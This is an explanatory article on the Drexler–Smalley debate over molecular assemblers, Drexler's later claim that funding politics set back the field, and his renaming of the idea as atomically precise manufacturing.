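# Eric Drexler's later account of the Smalley debate and his case for atomically precise manufacturing

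## What Drexler and Smalley argued about, 2001 to 2003

The Drexler–Smalley debate was a public dispute over whether machines could build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where a design requires. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had proposed such machines in the 1980s. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, argued in 2001 that they could never work, and the two traded articles and open letters until December 2003. Drexler later gave his own account of the debate, most fully in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, and renamed his proposal atomically precise manufacturing.

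Both men had standing in the field. Drexler had brought the word "nanotechnology" into general use, held an MIT doctorate in the subject and had cofounded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that prepares the public for future technologies. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Nanotechnology*, the magazine feature that contained the last round of the debate, Rudy Baum (2003) described Smalley as a leading advocate of a coordinated national research effort. The US government had announced such an effort, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in January 2000. Smalley had read Drexler's first book in 1991 and credited it with starting his own work in nanotechnology.

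### The assembler of 1986 and the factory of 1992

In his first book, *Engines of Creation*, written for general readers, Drexler (1986) imagined a device called an assembler, small enough to fit inside a living cell. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint his description at length. The assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape, a long molecule whose bumps encode instructions as holes do in punched paper. Its signals move the arm and change the tool at the tip. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses each piece against the unfinished structure, where a chemical reaction bonds it in place.

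This kind of chemistry is called mechanosynthesis. A mechanical device would control where molecules react by bringing them together at a chosen spot. In an ordinary flask, molecules collide at random, so a chemist who wants a reaction at one particular spot on a large molecule has to find reactants that tend to react there.

Drexler's arm would add about a million atoms a second. He estimated that a machine able to copy itself would need several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer, totaling under 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, building a billion-atom copy would take a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes. If each copy also copied itself, ten hours would allow 36 doublings, producing roughly 68 billion machines. Drexler calculated that the machines would together weigh a ton in less than a day.

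The same doubling lies behind "gray goo", the imagined disaster in which self-replicating machines escape control and consume the living world. Drexler himself put such a worst case into the book. He explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits that they would ignore the dangers. He has also maintained, in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), that the original text explained why sensibly designed replicators would depend on specially prepared materials and so be harmless. Novelists and filmmakers made more use of the disaster scenario.

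By then Drexler had changed the design. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, analyzes what people now call a nanofactory, a desktop-sized machine in which fixed molecular devices make small parts and larger devices join those parts into products. Drexler wrote in 2006 that further study had shown that tiny self-replicating machines were needlessly complex and inefficient. But the change was not complete, since Freitas and Merkle point out that *Nanosystems* also includes a free-floating "minimal" assembler, roughly a hundred nanometers across and made of about twenty million atoms. The public also learned about the factory late. When asked in 2004 what he would do differently, Drexler said he would have started describing desktop factories sooner, because a bulky box with a fan and rubber feet might have displaced the image of a swarm.

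### Smalley's article of 2001

Smalley was thinking of the swarm. In a government report on the social implications of nanotechnology, he had already dismissed self-replicating nanorobots as "an impossible, childish fantasy". The Foresight Institute passed the phrase on to Drexler's supporters in *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. Smalley gave his reasons in September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Its subtitle was a question about how soon Drexler's robots would arrive, followed by the answer "never". Drexler also had an article in that special issue, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001).

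Smalley opened by likening a chemical reaction to an intricate dance of atoms, then turned to a calculation. Suppose one assembler, working furiously, places a billion atoms a second. Chemists measure visible amounts of material in moles, and a mole is about 6 × 10²³ atoms, which for carbon weighs twelve grams. The time needed is

6 × 10²³ atoms ÷ 10⁹ atoms per second = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

or about 19 million years. A lone assembler is therefore useless for making anything a person could hold. Let it copy itself, though, and the picture changes completely. If the machine contains a billion atoms, Drexler's own round figure from 1986, it builds a copy in one second at Smalley's rate. After a minute there are 2⁶⁰ machines, about a billion billion, and together they turn out a mole of product in roughly half a millisecond. Replication entered the argument this way, as the thing that would make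 assemblers worth having. It also made them frightening, and from here on Smalley treated "assembler" and "self-replicating nanobot" as the same object.

Smalley's objection came from chemistry. Finney (2001) quoted the central passages in a mailing-list post, *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. Smalley wrote that the bonds holding an atom in place depend on the position and identity of all the atoms near it, so an arm that inserts one new atom must also control the neighbors. He estimated that an ordinary reaction involves five to fifteen atoms within a region about one nanometer across, and argued that complete control would require a separate manipulator for each atom.

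If this is true, two problems follow. The manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so they cannot be thinner than atoms, and so many of them cannot fit around so small a site. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem is that the atoms at the end of a manipulator will bond to the atom it carries, so it often cannot release that atom in the right spot. He called both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

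Smalley's argument rests almost entirely on the premise that each atom needs its own finger, which Drexler and seven colleagues attacked in a rebuttal later that year. Two of those colleagues, Freitas and Merkle, made the same case again in their 2004 book. They wrote that many reactions involve only two reactants, so if one is fixed to a surface and a single tip carries the other, no other fingers are needed. The researchers Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunneling microscope, whose sharp tip can move single atoms and molecules. On stickiness, Freitas and Merkle accepted that some reactions will certainly fail to release the load, but argued that this doesn't mean all of them will. Their favorite counterexample was the ribosome, the structure in every living cell that links amino acids into proteins in the order that genetic instructions specify. Because the ribosome has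 neither problem, they argued, neither can be fundamental to building molecules under program control.

This seems a good answer to the claim that the problems are "fundamental", but a weaker answer to the underlying doubt, since a ribosome makes only protein chains and Drexler wanted to make diamond.

The rebuttal also disputed Smalley's rate. *Nanosystems* assumed a million operations a second, and Drexler's group calculated that a machine running at Smalley's rate, a thousand times faster, would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. They were right about the discrepancy, but at the lower rate a lone assembler would need 19 billion years to make a mole of product. Any version of the proposal needs enormous numbers of molecular devices working at once. The factory design changed where those devices sit and whether each must be able to copy itself.

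### The letters of 2003

Drexler resumed the argument in April 2003 with an open letter, which the Foresight Institute posted online and sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He followed with a second letter in July, when Smalley still had not sent his promised reply. On December 1, 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the April letter, an answer from Smalley, a response from Drexler and a closing letter from Smalley.

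Drexler opened by accusing Smalley of publicly misrepresenting his work. He said he had never proposed what he now called "Smalley fingers", and had always proposed to guide chemical synthesis by mechanically positioning reactive molecules, without manipulating individual atoms. He argued that enzymes (proteins that speed up and steer reactions in living things) and ribosomes show that such work needs no fingers. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, then quoted Smalley's own observation that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

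The charge is mostly fair. The 1986 description doesn't mention Smalley's many-fingered hand, but it does include something close to the atom-placing arm. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler has the arm work "atom by atom (or group by group)". A chemist who knew Drexler through *Engines of Creation* had some excuse for picturing single atoms, but less excuse for ignoring "group by group".

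Smalley began his answer with an apology and praise for the book. He took Drexler to have conceded that fingers cannot place single atoms, and argued that larger building blocks make the problem worse because each brings several atoms that need controlling. He then accepted the comparison with enzymes. If the assembler uses something like an enzyme, he wrote in the exchange that Baum introduced, then it can do precise chemistry. But he asked where the enzymes would come from, and how the machine would select the right one, hold it, detect damage to it and correct its errors.

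Enzymes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is chemically unstable there, and living things make no silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminum or titanium. Smalley therefore argued that a water-based assembler could make little beyond biological materials, which rules out radios and lasers. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

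Drexler declined to choose. He had cited enzymes only as evidence that nature positions molecules precisely, and his nanofactories would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming replicators. Computers would control the work, conveyors would carry parts, and positioning devices of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. He thought systems engineers already had answers, such as redundancy, to most of Smalley's questions about errors and damaged components.

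Drexler's argument about the chemistry was brief. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site, he said, can do what a solvent and a catalyst do in a flask. Holding two reactants in the right orientation lets them collide in that position more than a trillion times a second, which speeds up the wanted reaction. Keeping other molecules away prevents most of the unwanted ones. Using transition-state theory, the standard method for estimating reaction rates from the energy barrier that reactants must cross, he claimed that suitably chosen reactants would allow a million synthetic steps a second with the reliability of a digital switch. If some combination gave the wrong product, the designer would choose another. His plan did use water in its first stage, when engineers would build molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution. They would then use those to make machines with greater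 control.

Smalley's closing letter was angrier. He wrote that Drexler had walked out of the room where they were discussing real chemistry and gone back to a "pretend world" in which atoms go where a computer sends them. He also made his best technical point in this letter, that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path from reactants to product through a space of very many dimensions. Ten atoms, for example, have thirty coordinates, while a robot arm holding a rigid tool sets six, three for the tool's position and three for its orientation. Forces among the atoms determine the rest.

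Drexler did not deny this, but he claimed that with well-chosen reactants those forces will carry the atoms to the right product unaided. So the disagreement had narrowed a good deal since 2001, from whether positional chemistry is possible at all to how many reactions it works for. Smalley expected "a very, very short list" of reactions, while Drexler expected enough to build factories.

Smalley ended the letter by describing a recent talk to about 700 school students in the Houston area, who had written essays on nanotechnology beforehand. Of the thirty essays he read, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. This concern helps explain why he fought so hard, though it has no bearing on whether the machines would work. According to Baum,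 Smalley believed that talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the whole field. Drexler, by contrast, had argued that the same dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously.

### What each man left unanswered

Smalley had asked Drexler to specify a chemistry, and Drexler mostly replied by citing *Nanosystems*. The magazine described one specific reaction in a picture caption. In this reaction, a tool pushes the very reactive carbon fragment on its tip into a strained double bond on the workpiece, twists ninety degrees to break one of the bonds holding the fragment to the tool, and pulls away to break the other, leaving carbon behind. The twist and pull directly address the sticky fingers problem by releasing the fragment. But the reaction was a design on paper, and neither man mentioned it in the letters. Drexler also wrote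 only a few lines about how to get from machines that work in water to machines that work without it. The science writer Steven Edwards complained in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that *Nanosystems* gives a manipulator arm's atom count as four million but doesn't specify which atoms, or how anyone would put them together.

Smalley never addressed Drexler's proposed factory. Drexler had told him that the design had no roaming replicators, but Smalley went on refuting a "self-replicating mechanical nanobot". He could have replied that Drexler's plan still involved copying, because Drexler expected nanofactories to build more nanofactories, but he did not. Nor did he support his short list with a calculation or an experiment. His insistence that an enzymelike tool must have a liquid around it also needed more defense than he gave it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who sided with Drexler, later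 cited experiments in which enzymes worked in liquids other than water. Drexler's allies emphasized Smalley's concession about enzymes and ribosomes. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a statement that the Foresight Institute circulated as *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*, contrasted it with the "magic fingers" that Smalley had said in 2001 were necessary.

Smalley published no further reply. He died of leukemia in October 2005, before Drexler published his retrospective accounts in 2006 and 2013.

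## Drexler's claim that Smalley and funding politics set the field back

After the letters of 2003, Drexler told the history of the dispute at least three times, describing a bigger loss each time. The first account, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), starts with a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined tiny machines arranging atoms. Drexler wrote in the abstract that this vision had made nanotechnology a buzzword and launched a worldwide race. In his account, researchers in other fields then applied the word to any technology with nanoscale features, which let them borrow Feynman's mystique for unrelated work. They formed a funding coalition and feared that public concern about the vision's dangers might interfere with their grants, so the coalition's leaders tried to redefine nanotechnology to exclude that vision. The harm Drexler described in this paper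 was that their arguments had confused public discussion of what the research was for.

He went further in the author's letter he added to *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the updated edition of his first book, and called molecular manufacturing (the older name for his proposal) "a taboo subject for a decade". But he was also hopeful, and presented the 2003 exchange with Smalley as a return to realism.

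By the time of *Radical Abundance*, Drexler thought the politics had set the field back. *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space*, a sympathetic review in The Space Review, summarizes the book as saying that the US government first funded the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) to pursue atomically precise manufacturing (APM), but that by 2004 its planners had removed every reference to that goal from the strategic plan and made nanoscale phenomena the focus instead. In this account, the United States and the countries that followed its lead then chose projects because they involved nanoscale work, whether or not they helped anyone build with atomic precision.

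Drexler was also harder on Smalley in this book. Philip Bowermaster, reviewing it in FEE's *The Reluctant Visionary* (2013), reports that Drexler called Smalley "the leading critic of what were wrongly said to be my views". In the notes, Drexler portrayed him as a main source of popular misunderstandings, especially the fear of deadly swarms of nanobots. The dates don't support that last charge. Drexler had described the danger himself in 1986, and Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, warned about self-replicating assemblers in Wired magazine in April 2000. Smalley kept the image alive, but people already feared it when his Scientific American article came out in September 2001.

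The rest of the claim needs more checking and has four parts: that the government promoted the NNI as a way to build things atom by atom; that the NNI's leaders then excluded this goal, partly for fear of alarming the public; that Smalley's authority gave them a justification, though he had refuted only a popular caricature; and that the field would otherwise have moved faster.

### How the government sold the initiative

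Officials often invoked atoms when promoting the nanotechnology initiative. Patrick McCray's *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005), a work by a historian, traces the campaign from the mid-1990s. Officials published a glossy brochure called *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee in 1998 about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray considered "straight from Drexler's writings". When Clinton announced the initiative at Caltech in January 2000, he stood beneath an image of the Western Hemisphere made of gold atoms. The official implementation plan followed later that year. It defined the essence of nanotechnology as working "atom by atom" to build large structures with a new molecular organization, according to the programmer John Walker, who quotes the definition in his review of *Radical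 Abundance* on his website Fourmilab.

In June 1992, Drexler testified to Senator Al Gore's subcommittee that molecule-by-molecule control could become the basis of cleaner and more efficient manufacturing, and Gore was enthusiastic. McCray places Drexler and his colleagues at the front of a wave that eventually brought federal money to "more conventional and staid research programs".

But when the initiative's advocates gave specifics, they promised other things. Lane and his White House colleague Thomas Kalil set out their case in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2005). They had argued that nanoscale science might matter as much as the steam engine or the transistor, that it would revive the physical sciences and train students, that companies would not pay for such long-term research, and that no country yet led the field. Their examples were a device the size of a sugar cube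 that could store the Library of Congress and a way to detect tumors before they were visible to the eye. Their list of "grand challenges" included manufacturing, materials, electronics, medicine, energy and space technology, but not a factory that builds products from molecules.

The budget matched this list. The 2000 plan proposed $495 million for the next fiscal year, up from $270 million, and Congress provided $422 million. The proposal included $177 million for basic research, with the increase going to individual scientists and small teams. Funding research this way is sensible for discovering new materials but poorly suited to developing a complicated machine. Annual funding had passed $1 billion by 2005.

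Some legislators still seem to have expected Drexler's machines. Adam Keiper, who edited the journal The New Atlantis and wanted the government to test Drexler's ideas, collected remarks there from the 2003 debate on a law to expand the program. He quoted Representative Michael Burgess of Texas on the move "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". In *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* (2005), the journal's editors added more remarks, including a House Democrat's prediction of materials and devices "fashioned atom by atom", and concluded that Congress wanted at least some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing.

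Burgess's remark is hard to read any other way. The other remark is weaker evidence, because "atom by atom" also describes what IBM researchers had done when they spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and the brochure had used that picture. These speeches also came three years after the first appropriation, so they are better evidence of what some members thought they were renewing than of why Congress provided the money in 2000.

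Drexler's phrase "the Feynman vision" also makes his proposal's origins seem older than they were. In *Nanotechnology in the UK*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones, who doubts Drexler's designs, described Chris Toumey's research on the influence of Feynman's lecture. Toumey found only seven citations of the lecture from the 1960s and 1970s. He asked leading nanoscientists, including the inventors of the scanning tunneling microscope, whether it had influenced them, and nearly all said no. He concluded that the lecture had its effect mainly through Drexler, who had promoted it since about 1980. So politicians who invoked Feynman probably didn't know how much they owed to Drexler, and neither man had much influence on the scientists who built the field's main tools.

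Jones thinks scientists bear some blame for the hype, and he asked in an essay whether they had helped to create an "economy of promises". Foresight Institute's *Parricide* answered him with the old joke about the man who kills his parents and then begs the court for mercy because he is an orphan. This is fair criticism of the officials behind the brochure, but it is less fair to a chemist who was already doing the same research under another name.

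### How molecular manufacturing dropped out

Drexler's allies had good grounds for saying that the NNI ignored them. Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* reports that none of the two dozen presentations at the NNI's 2003 conference dealt with molecular manufacturing, and direct funding for it was "nil". Keiper wrote in 2010 that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. But the NNI may have supported it indirectly. Jones assumed that the NNI had paid for some of the work on driving chemical reactions with a scanning tunneling microscope, which was about as close to mechanosynthesis as anyone had come.

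It is less clear that anyone redefined the goal between 2000 and 2004. Lane and Kalil describe a program that emphasized both the unusual properties of materials at 1 to 100 nanometers and the ability to control matter at that scale. The official definition that McCray gave in 2005 still included the ability "to control or manipulate on the atomic scale". If The Space Review's summary is right, in 2004 the planners dropped the idea of manufacturing through such control. The interest in small-scale phenomena had been there from the start.

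The clearest case of exclusion is a change to the study proposed in the 2003 nanotechnology bill. An early version called for an evaluation of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing and, if possible, a timeline and a research agenda. Someone changed the wording very late in the process, and the final law required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Chemists had already achieved self-assembly, in which molecules join into structures without machinery to guide them, so Keiper argued that the change had gutted the study.

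Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies. Its president, F. Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed them for inventing "an elaborate fantasy" about a cabal. But according to Keiper, another Alliance official had already admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. This lobbying does not quite fit Drexler's account, because the lobbyists worked for companies and did not run the government's research program. The letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* cannot have caused the change either, because the House was debating the bill on November 20, 2003, and the magazine printed the exchange on December 1.

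President Bush signed the law that month. McCray's *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013) describes the people standing behind him: a venture capitalist, an advocate for nanotechnology businesses, a Republican senator and a Nobel-winning scientist, with Drexler "nowhere in sight". A few weeks later Modzelewski compared the claims of one of Drexler's allies to a drunk's hallucinations, so any return to realism that the exchange brought was slow to appear.

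Congress's change of wording didn't prevent an official assessment of molecular manufacturing. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was reviewing the federal program, and in February 2005 its committee held a workshop on the subject with both skeptics and supporters. One of the reviewers remarked that if the committee didn't look into the subject, "we can all go home!" The committee's 2006 report called for exploratory experiments, but no program of experiments came of it.

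Fear was part of Smalley's motive, as Baum reported at the time. The evidence that it motivated the program as a whole is weaker. McCray found that the NNI's advocates saw Joy's article as a danger, and at a Senate hearing in May 2000 Christopher Bond brought up the "hysteria and fear" over genetically modified food. But McCray found no direct evidence that Joy affected the debate in Congress that summer, and Lane and Kalil remembered very little opposition.

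The wish to look respectable predates Joy's article. In the mid-1990s Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation engineer who did most to organize the NNI, set out to strip nanotechnology of its exaggerated claims. Drexler's 2004 abstract is consistent with this, since he listed distrust and misunderstanding alongside fear. Drexler also made it harder for scientists to accept his view. In a statement as chairman of the Foresight Institute, he urged the government to make molecular machine systems a central priority of the NNI, and wrote that "policy makers need not defer to the judgment of narrow technical experts", who would have reviewed the grant proposals.

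### Smalley's share of the blame

Smalley had influence on the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). McCray thought he was perhaps the most persuasive witness at the June 1999 House hearing, where Smalley talked about his own cancer and the medical advances nanotechnology might bring. Smalley also pointed out that the money would go to individual researchers instead of a few giant laboratories. When he later called Drexler's machines impossible, he was one of the NNI's best-known advocates. In his open letter, reprinted in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler complained that Smalley had continued to misrepresent him at a press conference during an NNI meeting.

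But scientists had been dismissing Drexler for years by then. A 1991 article in Science called him "the apostle of nanotechnology", and one critic of that period used the word "nanoreligion". The chemist David Jones, reviewing a popular book on the subject, put nanotechnology in the "freak-show" of overoptimistic forecasting. If molecular manufacturing had been taboo for a decade when Drexler wrote his letter for *Engines of Creation 2.0*, as he said, the taboo began in about 1996, before the NNI existed and some five years before Smalley's article. Keiper attributes the loss of the study to the trade association's lobbying and gives Smalley's chemical objections no part in it.

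Smalley brought to the case against Drexler the prestige of a Nobel Prize and two memorable phrases, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers." Richard Jones wrote in Soft Machines' *If biology is so smart* that these phrases had become shorthand for the whole scientific case. Jones, himself a skeptic, did not think the exchange had delivered the "killer blow" that skeptics were hoping for. His view supports Drexler's complaint that a weak argument had too much influence.

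Drexler's complaint that Smalley caricatured his work is only half right. Smalley did ignore the factory design, which Drexler had published nine years before the Scientific American article. But the self-copying assembler came from Drexler's own book, and he was still defending it in his April 2003 letter. He told Smalley that "proposed assemblers" needed no fingers, but he didn't say that he had replaced the assembler with something else. A chemist reading that letter would reasonably have assumed that assemblers were still the plan.

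A blogger who found *Radical Abundance* largely persuasive makes a similar point in *Book Review* (2018). The reviewer expected "some sort of mea culpa" but found that Drexler never admits that his younger self spread the idea he now finds so annoying. McCray is kinder, and calls the nanobot an example of other people taking over Drexler's imaginings. That may be true of the bloodstream robots in novels, but it is hardly true of the box with the stubby arm. Drexler took some of the blame in 2004, when he said he should have described desktop factories sooner. If the blogger is right, Drexler left that admission out of *Radical Abundance*, the fuller history he wrote nine years later.

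Most nanoscientists probably knew neither design. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was one of the few who had read *Nanosystems* closely. In the comments on Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he described a recent workshop for scientists working on nanoscale problems, where most of the participants knew nothing of Drexler beyond the gray goo story. His own research students had come to the field because of images of single atoms or the discovery of fullerenes. People like these had never read *Nanosystems*, so Smalley's criticism is not needed to explain why they did not pursue its ideas.

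### Whether the politics cost years

The last part of the claim is the hardest to test, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Keiper revived it in 2010 with an essay in The Wall Street Journal, and Jones replied on his blog, Soft Machines, and in the comments at The New Atlantis. In his post *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, he summarized the story he was rejecting, in which chemists and materials scientists hijacked a program inspired by Drexler, spent the money on things like stain-resistant trousers, and then ridiculed him. Jones called this account "hugely misleading at almost every point".

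Jones's best argument is that most of the world's nanotechnology research took place outside the United States. He estimated the American share at only a quarter to a third. In China, Korea and Japan, he wrote, the American quarrel wasn't relevant, and people kept following the technology wherever it led. If politics in Washington had been the main obstacle, one of these countries ought to have pulled ahead.

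Drexler's answer, judging from The Space Review, is that other countries copied the American mistake. Lane and Kalil's account partly supports this, since they say Clinton's speech helped prompt foreign governments to spend more. But Japan had already chosen its own direction, and it did not build a nanofactory either. Its trade ministry had pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, nine years before the NNI, to help the country's electronics industry.

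Jones also thought the work was simply hard. Researchers had been using scanning tunneling microscopes to move atoms and drive reactions since IBM's demonstration, and he judged the method had so far been harder and less useful than people had expected.

Dexter Johnson doubted that a lack of money was the problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?*, he conceded that the backroom politics might well have happened, but noted that Moriarty had got funding for experiments in Britain and that Freitas and Merkle had kept publishing long theoretical works. Google and NASA were also paying for Singularity University, a school devoted to the kind of future that molecular nanotechnology was supposed to bring. Johnson advised the field's supporters to win over funders with results, as Moriarty had.

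Moriarty's grant is a better comparison than the school, since teaching people about a technology costs far less than developing it. It shows that a good proposal could find a sponsor, at least outside the United States, though one physicist's grant can test only a few reactions. Drexler's complaint in *Radical Abundance* was more about direction than total funding. He argued that confusion over what nanotechnology meant had kept engineering methods out of the field, so no roadmap could emerge, and a single grant doesn't fix that.

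Keiper asked only that the government fund the experiments the National Research Council had recommended in 2006. Four years later, he wrote, it had still not paid for them. If Drexler was right, the country should pursue the technology, and if he was wrong, "we should find out". In a reply to Jones, Keiper said he would still quibble about the NNI but did not think the two of them were "terribly far apart".

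Drexler's optimism about existing research is in tension with his claim that the field lost years. According to Bowermaster, he devotes a chapter of *Radical Abundance* to fields that already achieve atomic precision, such as chemistry and genetic engineering, and presents them as quietly laying the groundwork for APM. Walker recalls him remarking in the 1990s that "You can buy a lot of chemistry for a billion dollars." The government went on to fund a lot of chemistry. Jones pointed out that the DNA structures Drexler admired came out of self-assembly, a large part of mainstream academic nanotechnology. If those fields were the way forward, then much of the science went ahead without Drexler even after he lost the argument in Washington, and with it a program and the word "nanotechnology."

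The best support for Drexler's side comes from Lane and Kalil, two of the NNI's founders. In 2005 they complained of "cultural barriers" to research on materials and devices inspired by biology, and asked for at least one federal agency to have the budget and mandate to build up the field. They thought the government was neglecting this research, which is close to the route Drexler favored. Their explanation was that biologists usually study existing systems and don't try to make new ones, and they did not blame Smalley or a taboo.

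Moriarty wrote that in the fifteen years since IBM's work with single atoms, nobody had demonstrated any of the reaction steps Drexler described in *Nanosystems*, and that he did not know of any group trying. Drexler's supporters could take this as proof of neglect, while Jones could answer that the people able to try had seen no promising way to start. A serious attempt, even a failed one, would have helped settle who was right, but according to Keiper, the federal government had not funded one by 2010.

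## What "atomically precise manufacturing" means and why Drexler changed the name

By 2013 Drexler had stopped fighting for the word "nanotechnology" and was calling his proposal atomically precise manufacturing (APM). In a September interview with the University of Groningen, *The solution to all our problems* (2013), he said the old word was "too broad and flexible" and drew attention away from the real subject. He had been blunter in February, when he said in the Forbes interview *Nanotechnology's Revolutionary Next Phase* (2013) that looking for APM in ordinary materials science was like expecting "a Swiss watch out of a cement mixer".

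In October, Drexler gave a different reason in the first article of a Guardian series. He wanted to separate APM from a "clinging miasma of popularised mythologies", such as Star Trek replicators and "nanomagicbots". Leitl (2013) reposted the article on a mailing list as *Big nanotech*.

Drexler already had a narrower name than "nanotechnology," so that word's vagueness doesn't fully explain the change. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech* (2003), written for a Royal Society working group, he said he had used "molecular manufacturing" since the early 1990s. He also wrote that the public's main fears about nanotechnology came from the word's earlier use as a label for molecular manufacturing. The name "molecular manufacturing" had a bad reputation too, which may be why he dropped it.

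In 2003 Drexler suggested the name "zettatechnology". The prefix means 10²¹, which is roughly the number of separately designed parts he expected in a large product, and more than all the transistors the world had made by then. If a kilogram of carbon contained that many parts, each would average about 50,000 atoms. The name would have drawn attention to big, complicated products rather than single atoms, but he didn't keep it.

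APM seems to have come into use over the next few years. In June 2005 the Foresight Institute, then called the Foresight Nanotech Institute, announced a roadmap for "productive nanosystems" (*Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap*, 2005). The finished roadmap, Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), uses APM throughout. Its steering committee defined APM as any manufacturing technology that can make atomically precise structures, components and devices "under programmable control". Drexler sat on the committee and was one of the roadmap's editors. The term is therefore at least six years older than *Radical Abundance*. When Drexler told Forbes that "nanotechnology" had originally meant APM, he was applying a later name to his earlier idea.

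### What the definition requires

Drexler gave a narrower definition in January 2015 to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that was looking into the technology's risks. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), APM would use arrays of nanoscale devices to guide the motion of reactive molecules. This would turn simple, cheap chemicals into a very wide range of high-performance, atomically precise products.

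The raw materials are small molecules made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Drexler told Forbes that they could come in a can or a drum, like a large ink cartridge. All the molecules of a simple compound have the same arrangement of atoms, so the input is already precise, and the factory has to preserve that precision as it joins the molecules. It can also use other elements if they are available in suitable molecules.

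The nanoscale devices would join these molecules by mechanosynthesis. *Nanosystems* assumes that this process is precise to about 0.1 nanometers, which is less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. "Atomically precise" describes the finished product, since the pieces the machinery moves are molecules. Drexler has called the phrase "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularization, but in the Guardian he described devices that "move atoms and molecules from place to place", which could mislead readers in the same way.

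A data file would specify what the factory makes. Drexler compares the factory to a printer, which can produce any image because a file specifies where to put each pixel. The factory could still make only what its programming language could describe.

The output also has to be big enough to be useful. According to FEE, the example in *Radical Abundance* is an automated car factory about the size of a garage. Each stage makes parts roughly half the size of those in the next stage, starting from molecules.

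### Five cases that fall short

No one has APM in this sense. Drexler could not give the Groningen interviewer an example, and compared the request to asking in the 1950s for the largest sample of moon rock. But under the 2007 definition, APM already existed in living cells and in laboratories.

Carbon nanotubes are not APM under either definition. A nanotube is a material, so it could be a product of APM or a component in a machine, but it isn't a way of manufacturing anything. The usual methods of growing nanotubes don't qualify either, because a carbon-bearing gas reacts on hot catalyst particles without a machine guiding each molecule or a file describing each tube.

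Ordinary chemical synthesis turns simple ingredients into large numbers of precise molecules. The roadmap roughly estimates that one laboratory run produces a gram, or 10²¹ molecules of about a hundred atoms each. But the molecules meet by random motion, and chemists have to work out a new procedure for each product. Synthesis therefore doesn't meet the requirements that molecules be guided and that data specify the product. It also produces many identical small molecules, which are very different from a single machine of the same mass.

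DNA origami makes better use of digital data. Researchers design a shape on a computer and order short DNA strands that fold a long strand into it. By 2007 they could make DNA structures of about a million atoms. But the strands self-assemble without mechanical guidance. The method also works with only a narrow range of materials, and a typical run produced about a microgram.

The ribosome, Freitas and Merkle's favorite example, comes closest, and the roadmap's editors counted it as APM. They also pointed out that natural systems of this kind make billions of tons of material a year, so quantity isn't the obstacle. The ribosome falls short because it makes only protein chains, and no larger machinery joins them into whatever object a file describes.

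A scanning probe can place individual atoms under computer control, so the editors counted this technique as APM too. But it produces very little. A typical product in 2007 was a pattern of about a hundred atoms weighing some 10⁻²¹ grams, or 10⁻²⁴ of a kilogram. Most of this work also consisted of sliding weakly attached atoms across a surface, as IBM did with its xenon letters. That is much easier than guiding reactive molecules into strong bonds.

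The later definition adds a wide range of products and a large output, which nobody has achieved. Drexler sometimes distinguished this meaning by writing "high-throughput" APM or "APM-level" technologies. Without such a qualifier, the two meanings are easy to confuse. A ribosome is good evidence that APM is possible in the 2007 sense, but much weaker evidence that a garage could make cars.

### How APM differs from the older names

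"Nanotechnology", as the NNI uses the word, is the broadest of these names. It covers nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunneling microscopes as well as APM.

Sources differ on what "molecular nanotechnology" means. In a separate overview of the field, Open Philanthropy took it to mean the small, mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, and decided to study APM partly because Drexler considered the evidence for APM stronger. James Lewis's article for the Foresight Institute, *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*, treats the term as another earlier name for APM.

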